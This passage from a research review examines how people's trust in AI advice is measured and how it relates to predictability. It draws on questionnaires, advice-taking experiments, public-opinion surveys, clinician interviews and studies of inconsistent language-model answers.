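The high correlations make the answers harder to act on. If people who feel that they have seen too little of the system also say that it is inconsistent, a hospital can't tell from their answers whether to give its staff more practice or fix the program. Schuff and colleagues keep the facets separate because they may differ in some cases, such as for someone who has used an erratic system for years. The questionnaire still needs to be tested on such people. One of the aleatory statements is also questionable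 because it is about being able to tell the reasons for a decision, which is a matter of understanding. Mixing understanding with predictability also weakens Körber's subscale.

### Feeling able to predict and being able to predict

Schuff and colleagues' second study compared this feeling with how well people could predict a system's output. Another 200 people saw a program that classified short restaurant reviews as positive or negative. The program looks up a score for each word, adds the scores, and calls the review positive if the total is above zero. It handles negation badly, so it labelled "Wasn't good..." as positive.

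For some participants, Schuff and colleagues made the program partly random by adding noise, a small random number, to each word's score. The program could then classify a review with a total close to zero as positive one time and negative the next. One noisy version had twice as much noise as the other. The remaining participants used the program without noise and saw one of six displays, some of which explained its output. In total, there were eight groups of 25 people.

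Everyone saw the program's output for the same 20 reviews, two of which appeared twice so that people could notice any inconsistency. They then predicted its output for new reviews and filled in questionnaires on predictability and trust.

Noise made people's forecasts significantly worse, but it did not significantly lower their feeling that they could predict the program. With only 25 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate drop in that feeling. Schuff and colleagues suspect that participants relied on their own reading of each review and mistook this for knowledge of the program, a mistake they could not make with the coloured shapes. If so, professionals might be especially prone to it. A nurse who has a good idea of the right dose may feel that she can predict the program's recommendation when she is only predicting what she would choose herself.

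Some participants saw a heatmap that coloured words according to their influence on the result, while others saw the same information as a bar chart. People with heatmaps felt better able to predict the program than people with bar charts, but they did not predict it any better. Schuff and colleagues could not tell whether the heatmaps had raised this feeling or the bar charts had lowered it. An explanation can therefore change how predictable a system seems without changing how well people predict it.

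People who found the program more predictable also tended to trust it more. The correlation was 0.558, so differences in perceived predictability could account for about 31% of the differences in trust. This doesn't show that predictability creates trust, because people answered both questionnaires in the same sitting and their overall impression of the program could have influenced both. The two also didn't always rise together, as people with heatmaps found the program more predictable than people with bar charts did but trusted it less.

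Trust was an even worse guide to forecasting ability. In a statistical model that controlled for the other measures, people who trusted the program more made less accurate forecasts, and people who found it more predictable made somewhat more accurate ones. Schuff and colleagues conclude that perceived predictability predicts forecasting success, but this conclusion depends heavily on the statistical model, since the plain correlation between the two was only 0.05.

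Researchers therefore have to test users to find out how predictable a system really is to them. In the usual test, which is also the one in this study, people forecast the system's outputs and the researcher counts how many they get right. For advice, it would be more useful to describe a case to the nurse and ask whether the program will get the dose right, because people can forecast an output, as with Ribeiro and colleagues' wolf classifier, without knowing when to accept it.

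### Ratings and decisions for each recommendation

The most direct way to measure case-level trust is to ask a question after every recommendation, such as "How much do you trust this dose?" Choudhury and colleagues did something similar when they calculated a trust score for each piece of advice. Repeated ratings can be tiresome, and they may make people think about trust more than they normally would. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* offers a version of Jian and colleagues' questionnaire that is short enough to use many times, with only three statements. These are about the AI assistant as a whole, so a researcher would have to reword them to fit a single recommendation and then check that they still worked. All three are positive, so they don't measure distrust separately.

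Behaviour is better evidence of reliance. The simplest measure is whether a person accepts or rejects each recommendation. If researchers know the right answers, they can also use it to detect over-reliance and under-reliance.

But someone can give the same answer as an AI without relying on it. Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, asked 295 people which of 80 photographs of faces were real and which were computer-generated. Each face came with advice, supposedly from an AI or from other people, which was wrong for half of the faces. Participants who said afterwards that they had not used the advice still matched it on about 44 of the 80 faces. They were right about 70% of the time, so even without looking at the advice they would have matched it on about 40 faces, 28 of the 40 where it was right and 12 of the 40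 where it was wrong.

To get around this problem, researchers can ask people for an answer before showing them the advice and for a final answer afterwards. They can then count how often people switch to the AI's answer when it differs from their own. Psychologists call this a judge-advisor system, with the person as judge. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used some multi-step procedure and four showed people the advice from the start (some studies did both).

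Suppose a nurse and the dosing program disagree about 20 patients. The program is right about 14 of them and the nurse's first answer is right about the other 6. She switches to the program's dose 12 times, a switching rate of 60%. If 11 of those switches are to correct doses and 1 is to a wrong dose, she ends up with the right dose for 16 patients. If 8 are to correct doses and 4 are to wrong ones, she ends up with the right dose for only 10. The switching rate is the same in both cases, so it measures how much she relies on the program but not whether she relies on it when it is right.

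Asking people for a first answer may change what they do next. A nurse who has already chosen a dose may be reluctant to change it, or may have thought about the patient more carefully than if she had seen the program's dose first. Experiments of this kind may therefore be a poor guide to how much people rely on advice in workplaces where the advice comes first.

### Weight of advice

When answers are numbers, people can move part of the way towards the advice. Researchers measure this with the *weight of advice*:

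weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

Suppose the nurse first thinks a patient needs 4 mg, the program recommends 8 mg, and she settles on 5 mg. She has moved 1 mg of the 4 mg between her first estimate and the recommendation, so the weight is 0.25. It would be 0 if she had stayed at 4 mg, 0.5 if she had chosen 6 mg, and 1 if she had adopted the program's dose.

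The measure is unreliable when the advice is close to the first answer. If both are 4 mg, the formula divides by zero and gives no result, even though the agreement may have made the nurse much more confident. If the advice is 4.2 mg and she goes from 4 mg to 4.4 mg, the weight is 2, so a tiny adjustment looks like extreme reliance.

A high weight isn't necessarily good, either. If the right dose in the first example was 8 mg, the nurse gave the program's advice too little weight. If it was 4 mg, she should have given it none.

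Averages can also hide case-specific distrust. A nurse who sees equal numbers of ordinary adults and kidney patients might give the program's advice a weight of 0.9 for the first group and 0.1 for the second. Her average is 0.5, the same as that of a colleague who gives the advice a weight of 0.5 for every patient. The nurse's distrust is specific to kidney patients, and it is well calibrated if the program does badly with them, whereas her colleague moderately distrusts everything the program recommends. To tell the two apart, researchers have to report the weights for each kind of case.

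### Why general questionnaires cannot replace these records

A general questionnaire has the same limitation, but more severely, because it gives each person only one or two scores, which stay the same from case to case. Those scores can't explain why someone accepts one recommendation and rejects the next. In Pearson and colleagues' experiment, people advised by the supposed AI agreed with it on an average of 30.5 of the 40 faces for which it was right and 17.9 of the 40 for which it was wrong. Their general attitudes to AI presumably didn't change from face to face.

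General attitudes can still be related to a person's average performance. Pearson and colleagues' participants also completed the General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale. Among those who had received AI advice, but not those who had received human advice, people with less negative attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from computer-generated ones. They may have followed the AI's mistaken advice too readily, but a researcher would have to look at which advice they followed, not just their attitude scores, to find out.

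Asking people how they used the advice doesn't solve the problem, because their answers can be a poor guide to how often they went along with it. Participants who said they had always used the advice agreed with it on only about 50 of the 80 faces. Pearson and colleagues infer that some of them misremembered. The question may also have been ambiguous, since the option they chose was that they always used the advice to help them decide, and a person can take advice into account every time and still reject some of it.

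The timing of the questionnaire also matters. Pearson and colleagues measured attitudes after the 80 faces, by which time participants had seen a lot of bad advice. That experience may have changed what they thought of AI, so their scores may not reflect the attitudes they started with. To find out how general distrust affects decisions, researchers need to measure it before people see any advice and then record the same people's decisions in each case.

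## What surveys and interviews show about general worry and willingness to use AI

Survey respondents usually say what they think of AI without seeing a recommendation from it. Their answers show how often people who worry about AI still use it, but not how general distrust affects a particular decision. Interviews reach far fewer people but give more detail about what those people distrust.

### Using AI without trusting it

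For its *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the survey organisation NORC asked 1,090 American adults in November 2025, "In general, how much do you trust the information provided by AI?" Half said some or a lot, 31% said not much, and 19% said none at all. NORC also asked whether AI would make American society better or worse over the next 20 years, which comes closer to measuring general worry. More people expected AI to make society worse (54%) than better (37%).

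NORC reports these answers separately for people who use AI daily, weekly, occasionally or never in their personal lives. Readers can use those figures to estimate how many of the people who gave each answer use AI at least occasionally.

| Answer | Share who use AI in their personal lives |
|---|---|
| Some or a lot of trust in AI's information | 85% |
| Not much trust | 55% |
| No trust at all | 18% |
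| AI will make society better | 80% |
| AI will make society worse | 55% |

More than half of the people who expect AI to harm society use it anyway, as do more than half of those who say they don't trust it much. People with no trust at all are the only group in which most don't use it. About 40% of the two low-trust groups combined use AI, 45 points below the figure for people who trust its information. The gap between people who expect AI to improve society and those who expect it to do harm is only 25 points. One possible reason is that a wrong answer harms the person who asked for it, whereas one person's refusal to use AI does little to protect society. But the two opinions overlap a good deal, since only 5% of people with no trust in AI's information expect AI to make society better.

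Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March 2026 poll of 1,397 American adults, found a similar mismatch. Although 76% thought they could trust AI-generated information only some of the time or hardly ever, 51% had used AI to research something they were curious about. Even if all of the remaining 24% had used AI for research, at least 27% of adults had done so despite their low trust. But most of the 76% chose "only some of the time", which someone with well-calibrated trust in an unreliable system would also choose.

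The same poll suggests that worry about AI and distrust of its information are different things. Among people who felt they knew a great deal about AI, 50% were very concerned about it, but 25% thought they could hardly ever trust its information. Among those who felt they knew hardly anything, the figures were 31% and 44%.

Surveys in other countries find the same gap between trust and use, but their wording can exaggerate it. Ipsos (2026) reports that a strong majority of people around the world, including two in three of those under 35, don't always trust AI tools but use them anyway. Ipsos calls this a "say-do gap" and suspects that people use the tools because they fear missing out. But "don't always trust" also describes someone who trusts a tool nine times out of ten, and using the tool is consistent with that level of trust.

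People may also use AI for things that don't matter much, or without choosing to. In a February 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), 60% of American adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, which appear whether or not anyone asked for them. Other uses are harder to explain this way. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports that more than a quarter of Americans had used AI for medical information in the past week, and that just as many had acted on an AI answer without checking it. Some may have found checking too difficult. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll of 1,036 American adults, only 20% said it was easy to check whether AI-generated information was accurate.

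More Americans are using AI even though worry about it remains high. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026), the share of American adults who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023 and has changed little since. The share who use chatbots rose from about a third in 2024 to 49% in February 2026, according to another Pew survey reported by The Next Web (2026). We can't tell from these totals whether the new users were worried about AI or had never worried much.

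The surveys also can't show whether trust leads to use or use leads to trust. Gallup and Microsoft polled people in 37 countries and found that frequent users generally trusted AI more and worried less, according to Gault's *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (2026). A Gallup scientist told Gault that the biggest unanswered question was which causes which. Comparing countries doesn't settle it either. Wealthy countries tend to have many daily users, yet the Netherlands, Canada and Britain were among the most worried, and the United States was one of only three countries where negative feelings about AI outweighed positive ones. Gallup's trust question covered only whether AI provides accurate information.

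### How answers change with the task

People's answers about AI change considerably when a question names a field. In the Quinnipiac poll, 64% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in education. For health care, 45% expected more harm and 43% more good. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes. It found that people tend to support AI that adds to human abilities, as in medical diagnosis, and to be more sceptical when it replaces human judgement or threatens civil liberties. However, 99 of the studies dealt with AI in general.

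Quinnipiac also asked people to imagine that an AI had been proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Even then, 81% wanted a combination of the two, 14% wanted only the human, and 3% only the AI. A computer scientist at the university took this as a sign of distrust. It may be, but wanting both is also sensible if the human can catch some of the AI's mistakes.

In *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk*, Michel and Siegrist (2026) asked 923 people in German-speaking Switzerland about 17 tasks. For each task, participants moved a slider to show how much of the work they wanted AI to do, from 0 (all human) to 100 (all AI). They also rated how objective the task was and how serious the risks would be if something went wrong. The table gives the average ratings for eight of the tasks and the share of people who wanted no AI.

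| Task | AI involvement wanted | Objectivity | Risk | Wanted no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 67 | 59 | 40 | 2% |
| Forecasting the weather | 62 | 63 | 41 | 4% |
| Grading a maths exam | 49 | 69 | 42 | 10% |
| Grading an essay | 33 | 51 | 44 | 14% |
| Composing a song | 33 | 33 | 25 | 17% |
| Making a medical diagnosis | 33 | 65 | 72 | 13% |
| Selecting a medical treatment | 31 | 59 | 71 | 15% |
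| Delivering a court judgment | 22 | 63 | 71 | 24% |

People wanted equally little AI in composing a song and in making a diagnosis, but apparently for different reasons. They saw the song as a matter of taste and the diagnosis as dangerous to get wrong. The two kinds of grading carried about the same risk in their eyes, yet they wanted much more AI for the maths exam, which they considered more objective. Across the 17 tasks, objectivity and risk together accounted for about half of the differences in how much AI people wanted. (The paper's abstract says that people wanted more AI in subjective tasks, but its data show the opposite.)

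Even for diagnosis and treatment, only about one in seven participants wanted no AI at all. Apparently, few of the participants would refuse AI in medicine on principle, but the question was about sharing the work, and they didn't have to accept any particular diagnosis.

Michel and Siegrist then compared people with each other. They measured three general attitudes: confidence that society will cope with future problems, trust in strangers, and trust in AI companies and the authorities that regulate them. They also measured trust in AI itself with six statements, such as "AI makes fair decisions", and distrust of AI with two statements about whether it can intentionally do bad things or give wrong advice.

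People who trusted AI more wanted it to do more. For 14 mostly objective tasks, the general attitudes were related to how much AI people wanted only through their trust in AI. For example, people who trusted companies and regulators tended to trust AI more. Together, the measures explained 25% of the differences in how much AI people wanted for these tasks, but only 6% for the two subjective ones, composing a song and writing a novel. Since everyone answered all the questions in a single survey, the data would also fit other explanations, such as people trusting AI because they already liked using it.

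Distrust of AI was not significantly related to how much AI people wanted in either kind of task. Michel and Siegrist suggest that people care more about whether AI is competent than about whether it means harm. This would help explain why so many people who fear AI's effects on society still use it. But the distrust score is based on two statements about bad intentions, so someone who thinks AI is well-meaning but erratic would get a low score. The study therefore leaves open whether worry about unpredictability affects how much AI people want.

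### Trust, risk and uncertainty in health care

*Trust, Risk, and Uncertainty Surrounding the Use of AI in Health Care* (Godinho Nascimento, Abdulkarim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 studies of public opinion published between 2022 and 2024. It distinguishes trust from confidence. People can have confidence in a system because it is predictable, regulated and competent, whereas trusting it means taking a risk without knowing what will happen. On this view, making an AI more predictable gives people less need to trust it. Only 20 of the 41 studies defined trust.

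Twenty-four of the studies addressed how trust relates to risk or uncertainty. Some found that people who saw more risk trusted or used AI less. People also seemed more willing to accept AI in dermatology or radiology than in surgery, where mistakes seem more serious. In one study, people trusted an AI less than a human expert but more than a human novice. People who were very anxious about their health found AI diagnoses less acceptable, but there were signs that trust in AI rose when people were thinking about death, as during the COVID-19 pandemic.

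In these studies, "uncertainty" could mean patients' doubts about their own health, not knowing how to deal with a chatbot, or unclear regulation. A more predictable AI wouldn't necessarily help with any of these. Godinho Nascimento and colleagues also note that no one has explored why people trust AI in one use but not in another. Researchers would need to know this to separate general distrust from case-specific distrust.

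Chai, Abraham and colleagues (2026), in *Lower trust in artificial intelligence than physicians coexists with high willingness*, surveyed 110 men with prostate cancer who were under active surveillance, which means that doctors monitor the cancer with repeated tests and treat it only if it progresses. These men regularly have to decide whether to keep waiting, so the survey came closer to a real decision. On a scale from 0 to 10, their median trust was 8 for urologists and 6 for AI in healthcare. The gap was smaller for specific tasks, with a median of 8 for radiologists and pathologists and 7 for AI trained to read prostate scans or biopsies.

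The men then imagined that a doctor had said they could safely choose either treatment or further surveillance, and that an AI recommended one of the two. Only four rejected the AI's advice outright when it recommended surveillance, and five when it recommended treatment. Most of the others would consider the advice but talk to a doctor or do their own research first. Three would fully accept advice to continue surveillance, and none would fully accept advice to have treatment.

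Chai and colleagues conclude that patients may start using AI before they fully trust it. That is plausible, but considering AI's advice and then asking a doctor involves little risk, so it requires little trust. If trust means being willing to rely on AI when something is at stake, it is more telling that none of the men would have treatment on an AI's advice alone. The men were also predicting their own behaviour, and a frightened patient given a real recommendation might ignore it or follow it without asking anyone.

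The survey provides little evidence about patients who distrust AI, because only 12 of the 110 men rated their trust between 0 and 3. One of the 12 would not consider AI advice to continue surveillance, and three would not consider AI advice to have treatment. Three out of 12 is 25%, but with such a small group the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 57%. That range also assumes that the 12 were typical of distrustful patients, which is doubtful because men who wanted nothing to do with AI may not have responded. Chai and colleagues recruited mainly through a newsletter for men under active surveillance and estimate that 5.5% of its subscribers responded.

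The men worried mostly about AI's performance. Errors in diagnosis or interpretation concerned 57% of them, a lack of human oversight 48%, and privacy only 21%. More than half (55%) would trust AI more if it proved more accurate than doctors, and 32% would if it proved equally accurate. But a patient who ticked "errors" may have meant either that AI makes too many mistakes or that nobody can tell which of its answers are wrong.

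Most surveys don't resolve this ambiguity because they measure how accurate, beneficial or worrying people think AI is, and rarely whether people feel they can predict what it will do. They also seldom cover the form of global worry that Afroogh and colleagues describe. Biały and colleagues found that artificial general intelligence was almost absent from the studies they reviewed.

### What clinicians and patients distrust

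Interviews can show what people mean when they say an AI might be wrong. *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* draws on interviews with 22 clinicians between November 2025 and February 2026. Some had used AI tools, while others were imagining what using them would be like.

Seventeen of the 22 worried that AI could be wrong while sounding confident. A surgeon pointed out that doctors can usually detect a junior colleague's mistake, partly because the colleague sounds unsure. An AI's wrong answers may sound just like its right ones. This worry is case-specific, and it is about unpredictability because the clinician can't tell which recommendation to doubt.

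Several clinicians wanted proof that AI worked on Jordanian patients, and they named the mistakes they expected. An infectious disease specialist said that bacteria in Jordan and the United States resist different antibiotics, so an AI trained on American prescriptions might recommend the wrong drug. A hospital pharmacist said that tools validated on Western populations often misjudge the kidney function of elderly Jordanians. Both errors follow a pattern, so clinicians who know about them can allow for them.

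Another pharmacist described errors that are much harder to foresee. Many patients take herbal remedies without telling anyone, and an AI can't warn that a remedy interacts with a drug if the remedy isn't in its data. The pharmacist can't tell from the patient's record which recommendations this affects, so the only way to catch these errors is to ask every patient.

The clinicians' trust also depended on the task. A neurologist trusted AI more to find patterns in brain scans than to work out why a patient wasn't taking their medicine, and added, "The moment it tries to do everything, I trust it less." Another clinician was comfortable with AI that flags an abnormal heart tracing but not with AI that chooses a drug: "Flagging creates a conversation. Prescribing closes it." In a simple case of epistemic unpredictability, a general practitioner who had never seen AI in a clinic couldn't say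 whether to trust it, because "I do not know what I would be trusting".

Drogt, Jongsma and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 Dutch cardiologists and 20 patients for *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*. The interviews were about a single program that uses ordinary health records to identify people with chest complaints who probably don't have coronary artery disease and could avoid a scan. They took place in 2020 and 2021, before chatbots became popular, and the participants had not yet used the program.

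Ten of the cardiologists and 14 of the patients said they would need evidence that the program was valid before trusting its results. But one cardiologist said that a tool validated on a group of patients "does not always apply to the patient directly opposite you". Validation can therefore justify trusting a program in general but leave a doctor unsure whether its result is right for a particular patient.

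Some participants would resolve that doubt with their own judgement. One cardiologist would always overrule the program if something felt wrong, and one patient would not trust an all-clear while still having a lot of symptoms. Ten patients and seven cardiologists expected that people with symptoms might want a scan whatever the program recommended. Drogt and colleagues warn that clinicians who follow AI only when it confirms their intuition may repeat their own biases, such as overlooking heart disease in women. Such clinicians would also gain little from the program, because its advice would never change their decisions. Some of the cardiologists proposed using it mainly in doubtful cases, which makes more sense because their own judgement is least reliable in those cases.

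Not all the concerns in the two sets of interviews were about what the AI would recommend.

| Concern | What it is about |
|---|---|
| The AI sounds confident when it is wrong | Unpredictability of a single recommendation |
| Nobody has tested it on local patients | Unpredictability in unfamiliar circumstances |
| Its result conflicts with symptoms or clinical intuition | Doubt about a single recommendation |
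| The clinician has never seen such a system work | Too little experience of the system |
| The law doesn't settle who is liable for harm | Accountability |
| Patient records may go to servers abroad | Privacy |
| Health insurers are involved in its development | Motives of the people behind it |

Clinicians worry about liability partly because AI is unpredictable. If they could tell when an AI was wrong, they could avoid harming anyone and would worry much less about liability. In the Netherlands, ten of the 11 cardiologists thought clinicians should remain fully responsible for decisions made with the program, although some were uneasy about being responsible for errors they might not be able to detect. In Jordan, a psychiatrist said no law settled whether the doctor, the hospital or the software company would be liable. Many of the Jordanian clinicians said that without clear rules they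 would fall back on conventional practice, whatever the AI recommended.

A hospital that looked only at its records could easily mistake this for general distrust of AI, because the clinicians would be rejecting good and bad recommendations alike. Better accuracy might not change their behaviour, but a law protecting clinicians who acted in good faith on a validated system might. Privacy concerns have even less to do with unpredictability. A pharmacist who objects to sending patients' records to another country would still object if the program got every dose right.

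## Experiments that change how predictable the AI is

Surveys can show that people who distrust AI use it less, but not that unpredictability is the reason. To test this, researchers have to make an AI more or less predictable and see whether people treat its advice differently. Such experiments change one system at a time, so they provide evidence about system-level trust and case-specific doubt, but not about whether fears about AI in general have the same effect.

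### Learning which answers to doubt

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied this with a game. Players saw objects of different shapes, colours and sizes on an imaginary assembly line, and an AI called Marvin suggested whether each one was defective. Players could accept the suggestion or press a button that always gave the right answer. They earned 4 cents for accepting a right suggestion, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing for pressing the button. Accepting was therefore worthwhile only if Marvin had a better than 80% chance of being right.

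The game made objects defective at random, so nobody could learn to judge them unaided. The only way to earn much was to learn Marvin's error boundary.

In the simplest versions, Marvin was wrong about every object of one kind, such as red squares, and right about all the others. In a harder version it was wrong about two kinds, such as red squares and small circles. Players earned more when they had only one kind to learn. They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, which gave players more possible patterns to consider.

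A case-specific doubt can start out too narrow, as one player's record shows. Marvin was wrong about small circles of any colour. After losing money on a small red circle, the player began to override Marvin on small red circles, but then lost money on small blue ones. She learned to override those too, made a mistake on another red one, and only then worked out that colour didn't matter. She made most of her mistakes before round 45. Doubt can also be too broad. A nurse who sees a dosing program make a mistake with an elderly kidney patient might start to doubt its doses for everyone over 80.

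Bansal and colleagues then made the errors partly random.

| Chance of error on the error-prone kind | Chance of error on other objects | Did players' choices improve? |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | Yes |
| 85% | 0% | Yes |
| 70% | 0% | Yes |
| 85% | 15% | Hardly; only about half of players made the best choice |

When the AI, Marvin, made errors at random within one kind of case, players had more trouble learning when it would be wrong, but they still improved with practice. They barely improved when Marvin could be wrong about any case.

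Random errors made the pattern harder to find and less valuable to players who found it. When Marvin was always right about ordinary objects, accepting its suggestion on one of them earned 4 cents. When it was wrong about 15% of them, accepting earned an average of only 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16). More practice could not recover the other 3 cents, because random errors are a source of aleatory unpredictability. Practice can reduce the epistemic unpredictability that comes from a complicated pattern.

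Errors can also look random when they aren't. Bansal and colleagues point out that an AI may use information its user can't see. In the game, Marvin could use an object's contents as well as its appearance. If its errors had depended on the contents, they would have followed a strict rule that no player could discover. A nurse would have the same problem if a dosing program made errors for patients with a certain blood test result that her screen didn't show. Displaying the result would let her foresee the errors without any change to the program.

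The game probably makes learning look easier than it is. Each condition had 25 people, and Bansal and colleagues left out the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude people who weren't trying, which would also have excluded some who tried but never found the pattern. Players also found out immediately whether each choice was right, which few people do at work.

In a more complicated game, experience alone seems to have taught people little. In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) recruited people who had already played the strategy game StarCraft II for 50 to 100 hours. In a small version of the game, players could let an AI control some of their soldiers, which helped in some situations and did harm in others. Before receiving explanations of the AI's decisions, many players relied on ideas about how game AIs behave, and these ideas were often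 badly wrong and hard to correct. Players' understanding of when the AI did well did not improve significantly until they received the explanations, and their scores then improved too.

The same project shows why watching an AI succeed can be misleading. Druce and colleagues trained an AI to play the arcade game Amidar, and it seemed skilful, turning away from enemies at the last moment. They then coloured in part of the board, as happens in normal play. This made the game no harder for a person, but the AI's score plummeted. It had memorised good moves for the situations it usually met, so a spectator who thought it had a strategy would have made confident but wrong predictions.

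### When an update moves the errors

Users' knowledge of an AI's error boundary can suddenly become outdated if the developer replaces the model. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, tested this with the same game. Players labelled 150 objects. Marvin was right 80% of the time in the first half of the game, then improved to 85% for most players.

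For some of these players, Marvin kept making mistakes on the same kind of object. For others, that kind became narrower, for example shrinking from all blue squares to only small blue squares. A third group got a version of Marvin that made mistakes on objects it used to get right. Updates that introduced no new errors increased players' earnings. The third group's update reduced their earnings, and for a time they did worse than people whose AI had not improved. Their earnings levelled off again as they learned the new pattern of errors.

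With these payments, a better AI could leave people worse off. A player who knew exactly which objects Marvin got wrong would earn an average of 3.2 cents per object before the update and 3.4 cents after it, a gain of 15 cents over the remaining 75 objects. Accepting just one wrong suggestion because of an outdated expectation costs 16 cents, which cancels that gain.

To see whether ordinary retraining causes this problem, Bansal and colleagues calculated a compatibility score:

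compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right.

A compatibility score of 1 means that the new version makes no new errors. Bansal and colleagues trained two kinds of model to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger set always made the model better overall, but compatibility ranged from 0.76 down to 0.40. In the worst case, a model for predicting deaths in hospital got wrong 60% of the cases that its predecessor had got right. Few real updates involve such a large increase in data, so these scores may exaggerate the problem. They could also reduce the number of new errors by penalising them during training. The first improvements in compatibility lowered accuracy only a little, but later ones lowered it more.

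These experiments are old and used simple classifiers, and their participants judged coloured shapes for a few cents, but they are unusual in directly changing the pattern of an AI's errors. Their results support the earlier arithmetic, in which an AI with foreseeable errors could be more useful than a more accurate one with scattered errors. The experiments measured what players did and earned, not whether they felt distrust.

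### Several answers to the same question

Language models are unpredictable in a way that most of those classifiers were not, because they usually choose each word partly at random from the likely continuations. The same question can therefore get different answers, but a chatbot normally shows only one, and its user may never find out about the others. People can also miss randomness in the output they do see, as many seem to have done with Schuff and colleagues' noisy restaurant-review program.

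In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) revealed the model's randomness by showing people ten answers to one question. Nineteen people, nearly all of them students, each considered one of four questions. Everyone saw a single answer from GPT-4, a plain list of ten answers, and another ten with similar sentences highlighted in the same colour. Half saw the single answer first and half saw it last. Participants filled in a trust questionnaire after each display and gave an interview at the end.

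The number of answers had no significant effect on trust overall. The study had only 19 participants, so it could easily have missed an effect. The interviews also suggest that the effect may have differed from question to question.

| Question | The ten answers | What participants said |
|---|---|---|
| Who invented the lightbulb? | Overlapped, with some different facts | Agreement was reassuring; one person took the extra facts as a sign of knowledge |
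| Which of three girls has an elder brother? | Reached different conclusions | Several doubted the model's logic |
| Is Jupiter denser than Saturn, and why? | Gave the same conclusion for differently presented reasons | Some trusted the model as much as before or more |
| What is the best way for an engineer to maintain a healthy work-life balance? | Shared a theme but sometimes conflicted | One person liked having a choice; another noticed the conflicts |

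Varied answers seem to have damaged trust most when the question had one right answer and the model kept giving different ones. One participant who saw the logic puzzle said they would have been inclined to trust the model if it had given a single answer, but that ten different answers showed "it has no idea what it's talking about". Another said they could not predict what it would do next time. With advice, people would expect some variety if they asked a group of friends. However, only four or five people saw each question, and the follow-up statistical tests made so many comparisons that a few apparent differences could be due to chance.

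Agreement between answers can also mislead users. One participant who kept getting the same main answer about Jupiter said they "wouldn't even check Google". That answer was correct, but agreement was a poor guide in the logic puzzle. Keira is the oldest child in her family and Clarissa is the youngest in hers. Both have brothers, so Clarissa must be the one with an elder brother. Of the ten answers that Swoopes and colleagues reproduce, eight began by choosing Keira and two by choosing Clarissa. Two of the eight went on to name Clarissa as well. A user who followed the majority would have chosen Keira, who could not have an elder brother. Newer models would probably solve this puzzle, but any model can repeat a wrong answer consistently.

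A larger experiment found that showing people an AI's conflicting answers can be useful even though it makes the AI look worse. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) gave 252 people one, two or three passages from an AI about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom and others named Germany. Lee and colleagues edited the passages so that each one's details matched its answer. Participants then answered three questions about what they had read and rated the AI's ability.

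People whose passages disagreed thought less of the AI but scored higher on comprehension. The effects were greater with two passages than with three, and reading three reduced comprehension. Two conflicting answers may have helped because they made people read more carefully, or because a conflicting pair always included the right answer, whereas two passages that agreed could both be wrong. Three passages may have been too much text. Understanding a passage is not the same as making a good decision, so this experiment supports only part of the case for showing people an AI's inconsistencies.

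### Answers that contradict themselves

Inconsistency can also appear within a single answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT and noticed that the participants treated contradictions as a sign of unreliability. They then ran an experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with the help of a fictional language model called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it included links to sources.

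Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources worked better because they increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. People relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself than when the explanation was consistent or missing.

The result about contradictions is weaker than the others. Only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and these arose naturally when Kim and colleagues generated the text. Because the contradictions were not assigned at random, those three questions may have differed in some other way that made people suspicious, such as having a more familiar topic.

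*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) removed this weakness by assigning contradictions at random. Its 604 participants each got eight questions, again with answers from Theta. The answers were split equally among four types: right and consistent, right but contradictory, wrong but consistent, and wrong and contradictory. One contradictory answer stated that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then that the government had completely banned diving there.

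| | Consistent answer | Contradictory answer |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who agreed with Theta | 85% | 62% |
| Confidence in their own final answer (1 to 7) | 5.2 | 4.7 |
| Asked a follow-up question | 22% | 43% |
| Time spent on the question | 57 seconds | 77 seconds |
| Participants who answered correctly | 45.1% | 44.9% |

Contradictions clearly reduced reliance and made people work harder, but they did not make people's answers any more accurate. (The main text of the paper states that consistency affected accuracy, but the detailed results in its appendix show that it did not.)

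This result follows from the design. Each question had only two possible answers, so anyone who rejected a right answer ended up with the wrong one, and vice versa. Theta's contradictory answers were right half the time. When people became equally reluctant to accept the right and wrong ones, they made as many new mistakes as they avoided.

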